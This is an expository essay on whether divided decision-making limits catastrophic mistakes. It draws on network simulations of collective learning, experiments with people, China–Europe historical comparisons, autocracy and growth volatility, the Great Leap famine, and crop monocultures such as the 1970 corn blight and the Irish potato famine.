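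In the ring, D has not heard about C's result and tests the new treatment again. If that test also goes badly, D gives up and the group loses the treatment. But three good results in a row would raise the belief of B, who sees D's work, to 59%, and B would start testing too. One more good result from each of them would then win back A, who sees D's results, and C, who sees B's. The ring gives the group a second chance at the treatment without making anyone a better judge of it.

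Zollman simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Rings found the better treatment most often and complete networks least often, but complete networks found it much faster. Zollman then tried every possible network of up to six people and found that those with fewer links were generally slower and more reliable. When only one person was still testing the new treatment, the chance that nobody would be testing it a round later was almost three times as high in a complete network of six as in the most reliable network.

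In this model, the mistake is rejecting something good. The decentralization hypothesis is mostly about people adopting something bad, and in that case slow communication only prolongs the harm in the model. When the old treatment is better, people in every network eventually learn this, because anyone using the new one keeps getting evidence against it, and people in well-connected networks learn it sooner. This assumes that users can see the harm in their own results, which drivers who bought leaded petrol could not.

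In a 2010 version of the model, Zollman made the success rates of both treatments uncertain, so a group could wrongly settle on either. Slow communication again helped, and so did giving researchers strong initial opinions that a few bad results could not shift. But groups with both slow communication and strong opinions often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds, so variety is useful in these models only if it eventually ends. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, likewise warn that methods of preserving variety can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

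Philosophers often illustrate the danger with research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria and concluded that none could live in the human stomach. His stain does not show the relevant bacterium well. Few doctors took the bacterial explanation seriously again until Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979. Warren and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that they cause most ulcers. However, researchers who reviewed the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's paper concluded that doctors had already dropped the bacterial hypothesis, so his widely read result may have made little difference.

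### Copying the best solution

David Lazer and Allan Friedman studied a different kind of search in 2007. In their simulation, a solution was a string of binary digits, and each digit's contribution to the score depended on several of the others. Changing one digit at a time could therefore lead to a solution that no single change would improve, even though a much better one existed. Each agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better, and otherwise tried changing one of its own digits. When every agent could see every other, solutions improved quickly at first, but everyone soon held the same mediocre one. Agents who saw only those nearby improved more slowly but ended up with better solutions.

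Part of the problem is that everyone copies the same leader. *Better than Best* adapts the simulation so that agents copy a solution better than their own, which need not be the best available. The group then keeps using several approaches for longer, which can produce a better final result.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) showed in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* that the copying rule can reverse the effect of network speed. They simulated 100 agents in ten different networks, repeating each run 1,000 times. When agents looked at three neighbours and copied the best, slow networks did better, as in Lazer and Friedman's work. When agents instead considered the most common solution among the three, fast networks did better. Copying the best lets one early success take over the group, and slow communication delays this. Copying the majority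 also slows the takeover, so fast communication can spread good solutions without eliminating the alternatives too soon.

On difficult problems, copying the majority in a small sample gave the best long-run results. But the simulated agents adopted a neighbour's solution only after checking that it performed better than their own. Governments that copied one another's COVID-19 policies could not check in advance how well they would work, and without that check, copying the majority could spread a bad policy as easily as a good one.

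### What happened with people

Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, asked people to guess numbers and showed them their own scores and their network neighbours' scores. In the first of three experiments, members of a group tended to converge on similar guesses without any pressure to agree, even when a different guess was equally good. In the other two, networks of tight local clusters did better when the problem needed broad exploration, and networks with more long-range links did better when it needed less.

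In a 2016 experiment described in *Collective minds*, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd asked groups of six to discover virtual chemical compounds at three levels of complexity. Some groups worked together throughout, while others split into three pairs that exchanged members twice. The groups split into pairs reached higher levels. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that such groups can do better because people who work apart find different partial solutions, which they can later combine. The occasional exchanges were essential, so the experiment supports partial contact rather than isolation.

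Winter Mason and Duncan Watts got the opposite result in 2012. They ran 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people, connected in one of eight networks, searched for high scores. Fast networks did better, even though this kind of problem should have favoured slow ones. People in fast networks also explored more, which contradicts the idea that fast communication makes people stop exploring. Barkoczi and Galesic point out that participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared, much like the majority copiers in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulation. This could plausibly explain the result, although nobody knows exactly what rules the participants followed.

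*Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020) used more realistic problems. In 16 competitions, data scientists tried to improve statistical models and adopted only solutions that beat their own. Groups with slow networks consistently found better solutions. This result also fits Barkoczi and Galesic's explanation, because the data scientists' rule for adopting solutions resembles the one in Lazer and Friedman's simulation.

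The human evidence is therefore mixed, and it comes from small groups working for short periods. It does suggest that the timing of copying matters as well as the network. *Copy or collaborate?* simulated groups that had ten rounds and could work together on new solutions before they began copying. After even one round of joint work, the complete network beat a line in which people saw only their immediate neighbors. People may be able to keep the advantages of open communication if they delay copying.

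### How narrow the effect is

The main criticism of Zollman's result is *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), in which Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the simulation with a much wider range of settings. In the original, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the better one 50.1%, and each simulated researcher runs 1,000 trials per round. Chance alone typically moves the result of 1,000 trials by about 1.6 percentage points, sixteen times the difference the researchers are trying to detect, so they are often misled.

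With ten researchers, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when it worked 52.5% of the time. Larger groups and larger batches of data also reduced the advantage, because misleading results became less likely to dominate. Slow communication helped noticeably only when there were few researchers, little data and two options of nearly equal quality.

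With groups of 100 and the original 0.1-point difference, researchers in the complete network still found the better treatment in 99.12% of runs, after an average of 20 rounds. Researchers in the ring found it every time but took 1,977 rounds. Waiting a hundred times as long to remove a 0.88% risk of error wouldn't be worthwhile for most decisions, but it might be to avoid an irreversible mistake, though only if people could safely carry on as before in the meantime.

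Rosenstock and colleagues also propose two ways to preserve variety without hiding evidence. Some researchers can keep investigating an option that looks worse, or the whole group can demand more data before it abandons an option. In a related model, in which agents sometimes tried the option that looked worse, complete networks did better than rings once the agents explored enough. If real groups behave this way, continued testing of the alternatives protects them, and slow communication is only one way to keep that testing going.

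Variety also matters for recovery, because a society can borrow only knowledge that somebody still has. *The origins of human cumulative culture* gives the example of a BaYaka population in Congo whose members collectively knew 32 medicinal plants, although no individual knew them all. Simulations suggest that complete connection makes a group less likely to lose a skill but makes its members' skills more alike, while extreme isolation lets small groups forget what they knew. In another simulation, *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links between agents raised their skill levels but reduced the number of different skills they invented. The average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links. These findings support the earlier suggestion that moderate contact protects best, but they don't show how much contact between countries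 would be moderate.

### Central and local coordination

The studies discussed so far have no central coordinator. *Coordination in centralized and decentralized systems* (Veetil, 2017) compares central coordination with local decision-making when messages contain errors. Numbered agents stand in a random order and have to arrange themselves from lowest to highest. In the centralized system, each agent reports its number once and the coordinator assigns the places. In the decentralized system, pairs of neighbours compare numbers and swap if they seem out of order. An agent that makes an error reports a random number.

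One error can cause a chain of others in the centralized system. If agent 3 reports the number 5, it gets place 5. Agent 5 must then take the nearest empty place, perhaps 7, which displaces agent 7. In the decentralized system, the same error causes one bad swap, which later comparisons can undo. Across 10,000 simulations at each error rate, the decentralized system left agents closer to their proper places on average, and its results varied less. However, the centralized system finished in a single step, and the decentralized system took longer to overtake it as the number of agents grew.

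This comparison is somewhat unfair to the coordinator, who hears from each agent once, while the neighbours have 1,000 rounds to correct one another. A coordinator who asked every agent 1,000 times and used each agent's most frequent answer would almost never misplace anyone, unless nearly every message were wrong. Much of the decentralized system's robustness comes from repeated checking, which a central authority could also do if it had the time and was willing to reconsider its decisions.

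Veetil suggests that the difference in speed explains why governments centralize in wartime and why most cities have a single fire department. Veetil also suspects that market prices make decentralized economies faster by carrying information over long distances, but spread errors just as far. A decentralized system could then lose some robustness as its members become better informed about one another.

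Agents can also be too independent. Quanta Magazine's *Smarter Parts Make Collective Systems Too Stubborn* reports on a simulation in which many agents jointly steered towards a target without communicating. When they remembered only one or two past outcomes, they reacted alike and the group zigzagged. When they remembered seven or more, too many stuck to old strategies. The group moved most efficiently when the agents remembered about five.

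### Loss, power and conflicting interests

In these experiments, a participant who tries a bad solution loses some points and can go back to the old one in the next round. Exploration therefore does little harm, and the main drawback of variety is delay. When a single trial can harm everyone, more exploration also makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

The participants also usually want the same thing. Rosenstock and colleagues cite a 2015 model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some agents try only to win the others over to their own view. Well-connected networks did better in that model. So if a company or government is spreading misleading evidence, cutting people off from one another may leave them more vulnerable to it.

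No one in these tasks can order the others to stop searching, either. In Zollman's ring, D can keep testing a treatment that the others have abandoned. By contrast, the Greek doctor John Lykoudis, who began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, reportedly with great success, could not get his results published, and the Greek authorities eventually fined him.

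## Statistical and historical comparisons of centralized and divided states

A ruler can order a whole country to stop looking for something better, or commit all of it to the same mistake at once. Researchers can therefore use the history of states to test the decentralization hypothesis in a way that experiments on small groups cannot. They usually compare China and Europe, because the two are similar in size but had very different politics for most of the past two thousand years.

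### Empires, invaders and population collapses

A single authority ruled China for 1,008 of the years between AD 0 and 1800. After Rome fell, no empire united a large part of Europe for more than a few decades, and by 1300 Europe had 114 independent states. Ko and colleagues attribute this difference to where invaders came from.

In their model, a continent is a line with people spread evenly along it. Invaders strike at one end or both, and do less damage as they move inland. Each government chooses a capital and pays for an army, which gets weaker with distance from the capital. If invaders threaten too large a share of the population, people revolt.

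If a continent faces a severe threat from one end only, an empire can pay for defence with the whole continent's taxes. If two states divide the continent, the one nearer the invaders has only half that revenue and must also guard against its neighbour, so it may go bankrupt. If weaker invaders come from both ends, two states can each defend the frontier near them, while an empire has to defend two distant frontiers from one capital, which is expensive. All the major invasions of China before 1800 came from the north, mostly from the steppe, while Europe faced Vikings, Magyars and Arabs from different directions.

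The model also predicts how well governments protect people. An empire pays for just enough defence to prevent a revolt, while competing states often protect more people than they need to because they arm against each other. The empire should therefore have lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but lose more people when invaders break through. The historical figures mostly fit these predictions.

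| Measure | China | Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wars before 1750 that killed more than five million people | 5 | 2 |
| Major falls in total population after the fall of Rome | 6 | 1 (the Black Death) |
| Taxes per person in 1750, as a share of the cost of bare subsistence | 6% | 27% |

Between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest, China lost roughly 30 million people, or about a third of its population. The fall of the Mongol dynasty in the following century may have reduced the population by up to another quarter. Europeans fought each other far more often, and the Thirty Years War was as deadly as China's worst wars, but European wars rarely devastated more than one region at a time. Political division seems to have contained the damage, but it also brought higher taxes and constant fighting, and it did not stop the plague.

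However, the comparison cannot separate the effect of having one government from the effect of living near the steppe. Ko and colleagues estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade made China 6 to 8 percentage points more likely to be united in the long run. If they are right, China was centralized because it faced more dangerous invaders, who would have killed many people under any political system.

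The Mongol conquest is also an awkward example of an empire's fragility, because China was then divided between the Jin dynasty in the north and the Song dynasty in the south. The Mongols conquered them one after the other. Population changes in earlier centuries are better evidence. Population fluctuated about equally in China and Europe before AD 400, when both had empires, and from 400 to 600, when both were divided. A difference appeared only after China reunited and Europe did not.

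Even this comparison depends on poor data. The population estimates that cover both regions are 50 to 200 years apart, so they can miss short collapses. Chinese official records show a fall from more than 50 million people to 7 million in the third century, but a collapsing state also stops counting people, and a modern estimate for the end of that century is 23 million. Counting wars is also difficult, because a rebellion that spreads across an empire counts as one enormous war, while the same number of deaths spread over several small European wars would not appear in the table at all.

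Ko and colleagues measure exposure to invasion and political collapse. Bad policies may have helped bring down some of these dynasties, but the figures do not show how often rulers chose badly or how far their mistakes spread.

### Autocracy and unstable growth

Modern economic data come closer to measuring the results of policy. Economists have used them to test Sah's prediction that a society's performance varies more when fewer people hold power. These tests usually compare autocracies with democracies, which is only a rough measure of how many people hold power.

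Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth rates varied more for autocracies than for democracies, both between countries and within a country over time. Both the best and the worst performers were more likely to be autocracies. Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2009) reports that the variance in their data was 4.5 times larger for dictatorships, so dictatorships' growth rates typically strayed about twice as far from the average.

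Later work with much more data has confirmed the pattern. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, used records from 184 countries, some going back to 1789, and found that economic outcomes varied more among autocracies than among democracies over both short and long periods. The difference is especially large among the worst outcomes. Between 1990 and 2009, income per person shrank over a decade in 28% of cases that began under autocracy, compared with 7% of those that began under democracy. Political scientists have therefore described democracy as a safety net. It may also help countries stop a decline. Imam and Temple, in *Political Institutions and Output Collapses*, studied 123 developing countries from 1971 to 2016 and found that collapses in output were more likely to deepen under autocracy.

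Poverty could explain part of this, because poor countries are more often autocracies and their economies are less stable anyway. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, in *Electing for stability*, compared up to 151 countries in each decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. After adjusting for differences such as geography, religion and legal origins, they found that growth was 0.19 to 0.54 standard deviations less volatile in stable democracies, depending on the decade. When they left out rich countries, the difference was statistically significant in four of the six decades. So poverty probably does not explain the whole pattern, although the size of the effect is uncertain.

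*Institutions and economic volatility* (Ponczek and Mattos, 2009) found that centralized former European colonies were no more economically volatile than democratic ones. The study used death rates among early settlers to separate the effect of insecure property rights from that of democracy. Some autocracies may be unstable because the government can seize people's property, rather than because few people make the decisions.

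False statistics are another problem. Researchers who compared official figures with satellite images of lights at night estimated that the most authoritarian governments inflate yearly growth by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. But multiplying every growth rate by 1.3 would raise the variance by only about 70%, far too little to explain a 4.5-fold difference. The true gap could be larger than the measured one, because governments that hide slumps make their economies look steadier than they are, and North Korea, surely one of the worst performers, publishes almost nothing.

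Sharing power may help growth even without democratic elections. Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, compared 176 countries from 1961 to 2010. Growth averaged 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in autocracies with institutions that shared power, and 1.4% in autocracies where one person or a small elite held it. Growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. Sharing power within a ruling party seems to have done more to protect average growth than to prevent extremes.

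Variation would be less worrying if the best autocracies did unusually well by their people. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) scored more than 100 countries on health, education, other public goods and the quality of government decisions. For any given score, democracies were at least as likely as autocracies to exceed it. Some autocracies had very fast economic growth, but no comparable group did exceptionally well on these broader measures. Singapore scored well, but it was an exception.

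### What happens when a leader dies

None of these comparisons shows that rulers caused the variation. Oil prices and civil wars also make growth unstable, and a slump can bring down a leader. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this reverse causation in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accidents after the Second World War. The timing of such deaths is unrelated to the economy, so a systematic change in growth afterwards is good evidence that the leader mattered.

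"Do Leaders Matter?", a 2005 paper by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, compared economic growth in the five years before and after national leaders died in office. Growth changed by more than chance would explain when autocrats died, but not when democratic leaders did. In autocracies, a leader who was one standard deviation better raised growth by an estimated 2.1 percentage points a year. The effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature limited the ruler. The poorest countries showed no effect on average, so poverty does not explain the result. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after he died.

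This is the best evidence that concentrating power makes a country's fortunes depend on one person's judgment, but it does not mean that people can tell good leaders from bad ones. In *Leader Value Added* (2020), Easterly and Pennings estimated the effects of 650 leaders on growth and could distinguish only about 45 of them from zero. Autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to be among the 45, because growth in autocracies is so noisy that even a large effect is hard to detect. This weakens the comparison mechanism, because if economists with decades of records cannot tell whether a particular ruler helped or harmed growth, neighbouring governments will often copy the wrong one.

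### The Ming voyages and the sea bans

Diamond's example of a despot halting innovation is the Chinese court's decision to stop sending out state fleets, which followed a struggle between the eunuchs who supported the voyages and officials who opposed them. Between 1405 and 1433, the admiral Zheng He had led seven enormous expeditions, which reached India, Arabia and East Africa. Diamond contrasts this with Christopher Columbus, who approached several European patrons and kept trying after they refused, until Spain's rulers agreed to pay. In a divided Europe, one ruler's refusal did not stop Columbus the way the court's decision stopped China's expeditions.

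The contrast is fair for state fleets. But a single ruler, the Yongle emperor, had also started the voyages, on a scale no European state could have afforded. The case therefore fits Sah's prediction of extremes in centralized societies better than the idea that such societies are hostile to innovation. It is also not obvious that stopping was a mistake. The fleets were very expensive and brought back more prestige than profit, while the dynasty still had to defend its northern border, where Mongols captured an emperor in 1449.

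The sea bans were a different policy, although popular accounts often confuse the two. The first Ming emperor banned private overseas trade in 1371, more than thirty years before Zheng He first sailed, and the ban remained in force while the state fleets were at sea. If Chinese emperors could commit the whole country to a policy, this trade should have disappeared.

Merchants on China's south-east coast went on trading illegally despite the Ming ban on private overseas trade, often with the help of powerful local families. When the government enforced the ban more strictly around 1550, many smugglers turned to piracy. James Kung and Chicheng Ma found in 2014 that pirate raids increased more in coastal prefectures well suited to producing silk, where people lost the most from the ban. In 1567 the court gave in and licensed private trade from a port in Fujian. Chinese merchants were soon carrying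 silk to Manila and returning with silver from Spanish America. The next dynasty, the Qing, went further in 1661 and forced people to move away from the coast to cut off supplies to Ming loyalists at sea. It reopened trade in 1684, after defeating the loyalists.

Chinese emperors therefore had less power over the coast than Diamond's account suggests. People who disobeyed them kept trade routes and seafaring skills alive, which made the policy much easier to reverse. This supports the hypothesis in one respect, because separate refusals limited the damage from an order that covered the whole country. But it also makes imperial China a poor example of a society with a single decision-maker.

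We should also be careful about treating Columbus as a success for decentralization. His freedom to keep looking for a patron led to European conquest and brought devastating diseases to the Americas. One patron's support was enough to impose these risks on the people who already lived there, even though other European patrons had refused him.

### The Great Leap Forward

The Chinese government of the 1950s had much more control over its people than the Ming emperors did. From 1953 the state monopolized the grain trade. It assigned each area a quota, took the grain, and used it to feed the cities and pay for imports. In 1958 communes took over land, tools and, in many places, kitchens, so peasants lost most of what they could have relied on in a bad year.

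An overestimate of the harvest then led to a famine. Local officials competed to report record crops, and the government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the true figure was about 200 million. Leaders believed that China had more than enough food, so they moved workers off the farms. The harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes in 1959, but the state took about 40% of it, up from about 25% two years earlier. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign that summer. Mao dismissed him and renewed the campaign, and other officials learned not to report bad news.

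Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared showed in 2015 that, during China's Great Famine, rural death rates were higher in places that produced more food per person. We would expect the opposite if crop failure alone had caused the deaths. They blame a procurement system that took a larger share from productive areas and could not adjust quickly when harvests were poor.

Suppose planners expect one region to grow 300 kilograms of grain per person and another to grow 200, and they set quotas of 120 and 20 kilograms per person so that each region keeps 180. If both harvests are 20% smaller than expected and the quotas do not change, the more productive region is left with 120 kilograms per person and the other with 140. The forecasting error is the same in percentage terms, but it does more harm where farms are more productive. Separate regional governments could make equally bad forecasts, but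 each would have a reason to keep more of its own grain when the harvest fell short.

Provincial leaders did have some freedom, and the results varied widely. According to official figures, about 69 of every 1,000 people in Anhui died in 1960, compared with about 12 in Zhejiang, which is also in eastern China. James Kung and Shuo Chen found in 2011 that career incentives help to explain such differences. Provincial leaders who were alternate members of the Communist Party's Central Committee, and so could hope for promotion, took more grain than leaders who were already full members. Many officials were making decisions, but not independently, because they were all trying to please the same superiors.

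Recovery began when the central government changed course at the end of 1960. It lowered grain quotas, let peasants have private plots again, closed the communal kitchens and sent about 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside. Imported wheat helped feed the cities. Anhui went further in 1961 and let households farm land under contract, until Mao stopped this the following year. National grain output returned to its 1957 level around 1965. Other countries helped, but most of the recovery came from the same government that had caused the famine, after a delay that killed millions.

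Some villages in Anhui returned to household farming in 1978. Harvests improved, and the practice spread across nearly all of rural China within about five years. China was still a one-party state, so this depended on the central government's willingness to tolerate local variation.

India is the natural comparison with China because it had a free press and competitive elections and has had no famine since independence on the scale of China's Great Leap Forward famine. But Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen pointed out in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that it led to more extra deaths every eight years than the Chinese famine had caused. Dividing power may have protected Indians from sudden, visible disasters, but it did much less about the hunger and disease that killed people steadily, and a count of catastrophes would miss most of those deaths.

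### From one state to all of humanity

Estimates of the famine's death toll run from about 16 million to 45 million, or between 2.5% and 7% of China's population. If a world government had made the same mistake everywhere in 1958, with the same death rate, between 75 million and 210 million of the world's roughly three billion people would have died. The toll would probably have been even higher, because there would have been no unaffected country to sell grain to the rest. The independence of other governments may therefore have reduced deaths by a factor of at least four or five. This is strong evidence for containment, but civilization would almost certainly have survived even a worldwide famine of this kind.

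The same problem affects the older Chinese cases. China recovered even after losing a third of its population, a scale of loss that modern countries have rarely experienced. None of these comparisons includes a mistake that would have ended civilization if more governments had made it. The comparisons can show that separate governments made disasters smaller, but not that they are the reason humanity survived.

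The record of autocracies could understate or overstate the danger of a single world authority. It could understate the danger because every autocracy in the data had neighbours that could help correct its mistakes, and a world government would have none. It could overstate the danger because nomads or generals of nomadic origin played a part in China's deadliest wars before 1750, and a world government would face no foreign invaders.

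The growth studies also leave out whether countries fail at the same time, which matters a great deal for humanity. Autocracies had more variable growth than democracies in most periods since 1800, but not between 1900 and 1939, when the First World War and the Great Depression hit many democracies together. These countries' economies depended on one another, and voters and parliaments could not change that by restraining their own leaders.

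## Crop monocultures

Farmers usually choose for themselves what to plant, yet millions of them can end up growing nearly the same thing. The result is a monoculture, a wide reliance on one variety, method or system, in which a single flaw affects everyone who uses it. Harvest records show how much each region lost when such a flaw appeared and what farmers did next.

### The American corn blight of 1970

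Most American maize farmers buy hybrid seed, which companies make by crossing two inbred lines. Maize plants have both male and female flowers, so a company has to stop the mother line from pollinating itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which are the male flowers. Companies later avoided this work by using plants with "Texas cytoplasm", which produce no working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. Maize inherits this kind of sterility only from the mother, so breeders could add it to almost any line.

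The change saved seed producers about $60 an acre in labour. Other sources of male sterility existed, but the Texas one became popular because it did not break down in hot weather, as Shike explains in *When the Corn Died*. Shike quotes an industry scientist who said that by 1970 companies were producing about 80% of American maize seed this way. No government had ordered this. Each company had the same reason to save labour, and the same method was the best one available to them all.

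The gene that made the plants sterile also made them susceptible to race T, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. This strain produces a toxin that harms plants with Texas cytoplasm far more than other maize. Don Duvick, the chief corn breeder at the seed company Pioneer, said in MPR's *Crop seeds, part 1* (1984) that breeders had not known about this susceptibility. The large number of hybrids on sale also hid the danger. In the spring of 1970 Art Hooker, a plant scientist at the University of Illinois, warned that these hybrids came from many inbred lines but had "essentially uniform" cytoplasm.

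Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, writes that scientists discovered the new strain in the Philippines in 1961, eight years before it appeared in the Corn Belt, the main maize region of the United States. American companies kept using Texas cytoplasm after this warning. When Hooker noticed symptoms in autumn 1969, the companies had already harvested the seed for the following year.

*corn panic* traces the blight's spread from southern Florida in February 1970 to most of Mississippi by mid-June. The weather was unusually warm and wet, and the wind carried the spores north. Some badly drained fields yielded only 10 to 15 bushels an acre. The national average fell from about 86 bushels in 1969 to 72 in 1970, a drop of 16%. This is closer to Bruns's estimate that the blight destroyed 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion, than to the 25% loss Shike reports. The United States grew about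 two-fifths of the world's maize, so the world lost roughly 6% or 7% of its harvest.

Recovery was quick. Seed companies had enough resistant or partly resistant seed to plant about half the 1971 crop, and the national yield rose to 88 bushels that year. Shike reports that the new strain was no longer a problem by the 1972 planting season.

The mistake was easy to reverse because companies used Texas cytoplasm for convenience and could do without it. Breeders still had maize with normal cytoplasm, workers could go back to pulling tassels, and farmers plant new maize every year anyway. Some alternatives had survived by accident. Pioneer had not yet put one of its new hybrids into Texas cytoplasm, and a company scientist gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres of it in Indiana. It did so much better than the surrounding maize that farmers drove from all over to see it. That field illustrates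 the comparison mechanism, but it existed because of a delay, not because anyone had judged Texas cytoplasm dangerous.

Comparison worked less well across borders. South African breeders withdrew Texas cytoplasm only after an outbreak in their own country in 1974, according to *Recent advances in the population biology and management*, a review of maize diseases in Africa.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* argues that the epidemic was an unlucky result of a useful technology, not the terrible error by seed companies that textbooks often describe. That seems a fair judgment of the breeders, but luck may not be the whole explanation. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018), in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery*, point out that a second fungus attacking the same kind of maize appeared at about the same time. With so much identical maize in the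 fields, any fungus that could exploit the flaw had an enormous supply of food. Having more seed companies would not have helped much if they had all copied the same method.

### Why growers make the same choice

The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains why breeding tends to make crops more alike. Breeders prefer to cross lines that already perform well, because unfamiliar plants bring in unwanted genes along with useful ones. Farmers want varieties that yield well and sell easily, and generally do not worry about vulnerability until it affects their harvest. The whole crop can become uniform without either group copying the other.

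Farmers may also keep growing a variety after experts tell them to drop it. Indian authorities removed the wheat variety Sonalika from their recommended list because it was susceptible to leaf rust, but farmers kept planting it over vast areas because it ripened early and its grain had a desirable colour.

Pinto beans are an even clearer case, because a scientist had predicted the epidemic. In the 1970s M. W. Adams built an index of epidemic risk from how similar American bean varieties were on 36 traits and how much land each covered. The index suggested that pinto beans had the highest risk, especially in Colorado and Wyoming. Within five growing seasons, rust reduced pinto bean yields in that region by 25% to 50%. Most growers had kept the susceptible varieties until then. Several years later, after another, lighter outbreak, these varieties still covered 40% of the pinto bean land in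 parts of Colorado, Nebraska and Kansas.

### The potato blight in Ireland and on the continent

Potato blight, caused by a fungus-like organism, led to an earlier and far deadlier crop failure. Observers first noticed it in Europe near Courtrai, Belgium, in June 1845, and it spread unchecked across borders, reaching Ireland by September. In *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*, Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda compare what happened in the affected countries.

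| Measure | Ireland | Belgium | Netherlands | Prussia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of arable land planted with potatoes | 32% | 14% | 11% | 11% |
| Potatoes eaten per person per day before the blight | 2.1 kg | 0.5–0.6 kg | 0.7 kg | 1.0–1.1 kg |
| Fall in potato yields in 1845 | 30% | 87% | 71% | Unknown |
| Fall in potato yields in 1846 | 88% | 43% | 56% | 47% |
| Deaths above normal | About 1 million | 40,000–50,000 | 32% more deaths than normal in 1847 | About 42,000 |

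Belgian farmers lost a much larger share of their potatoes in 1845 than Irish farmers did. In 1846 Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia also lost between 40% and 50% of their rye, which was even more important to their diet. Yet the crisis killed about 1% of Belgium's population and one-eighth of Ireland's. People on the continent were protected mainly because they ate several crops. Growing more varieties of potato would probably have helped less. Poor people in Ireland relied heavily on a single variety, the Lumper, but the varieties Belgians grew were also highly susceptible to blight.

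Biology explains part of the difference. Ireland's worst harvest came in 1846, the second year of the blight, when the crop failed almost completely, and the blight ruined most of the crop again in 1848. But Belgian and Dutch yields began to improve in 1846.

Poverty made the same crop failure much more lethal. According to Ó Gráda's *Ireland's Great Famine*, Irish income per person was about half that of the rest of the United Kingdom. The poorest third of the population ate almost nothing but potatoes, and a man might eat 4 or 5 kilograms a day. Potatoes made sense for families with very little land because a small plot produced so much food. But potatoes were already the cheapest food, so when they failed there was nothing cheaper to buy.

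British policy then increased the number of deaths. The government first relied on public works, which employed 700,000 people at their height but paid too little and often missed the neediest. Soup kitchens replaced the public works in 1847 and fed three million people a day at their peak. Deaths seem to have fallen while the kitchens were open. But when food prices dropped that summer, the government began to treat the famine as a local problem and left most relief to overcrowded workhouses, where about a quarter of the famine's victims died. It also refused relief to anyone who kept more than a quarter acre of land. Belgium, meanwhile, had banned food exports in September 1845, and its purchases helped double and then triple its imports of bread grain.

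Historians disagree about how many lives a better policy could have saved. Some argue that the food shortage was too large for any government of the time to overcome. Ó Gráda accepts that the crisis was extreme but thinks the government's determination to save money and make the Irish pay for relief must have raised the death rate. The soup kitchens support this view by showing that the state could feed people on a very large scale when it chose to.

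The Scottish Highlands' experience suggests that dependence on the potato was not enough on its own to cause a catastrophe like Ireland's. Highlanders ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish and lost about 80% of the crop in 1846, but relatively few died. They could find work in the industrial Lowlands, and landlords and the Free Church gave substantial help. The comparison is imperfect, because far fewer people were at risk in the Highlands and Scottish landlords were in a stronger financial position than Irish ones.

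Vanhaute and colleagues conclude that local institutions were best placed to deal with the crisis and that Ireland effectively lacked them. In the worst-affected parts of Flanders, local communities aided about two-fifths of the people. This supports a version of the decentralization hypothesis in which local bodies have enough money and authority to act. However, Ireland belonged to one of the richest states in the world, which could have supplied far more help than any Irish parish. British politicians followed the continental response closely, but it mostly confirmed their scepticism.

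Other countries did provide an escape, though the poorest could not afford the journey. By 1855 a quarter of all people born in Ireland were living abroad. Ó Gráda describes migration as a crude form of disaster relief that improved the chances of those who stayed as well as those who left.

### From Gros Michel to Cavendish

Banana exporters have replaced one monoculture with another. Until the mid-twentieth century, most exported bananas were a variety called Gros Michel. Growers multiplied it from shoots, so the plants were practically identical. Fusarium wilt, a disease caused by a soil fungus, spread through plantations across Latin America. For decades, companies responded by abandoning infected land and clearing more forest.

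Standard Fruit, one of the two main American companies, began switching in the 1950s to Cavendish bananas, which resisted the strain that was killing Gros Michel. Its larger rival, United Fruit, followed in the 1960s. Having a second company willing to try another variety probably helped the industry recover. Within a few years, though, nearly all exporters again relied on a single variety. Cavendish now makes up more than 99% of banana exports, as Gutiérrez (2026) reports in *Chiquita sees banana breakthrough with breedable Cavendish*.

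A newer strain of the fungus, tropical race 4, kills Cavendish too. It can survive in soil for decades, and growers have no cure. After spreading in Asia, it reached Colombia in 2019, Peru in 2021 and Venezuela in 2023, according to FreshPlaza's *Switching to Fairtrade bananas helps growers prevent the spread of TR4*.

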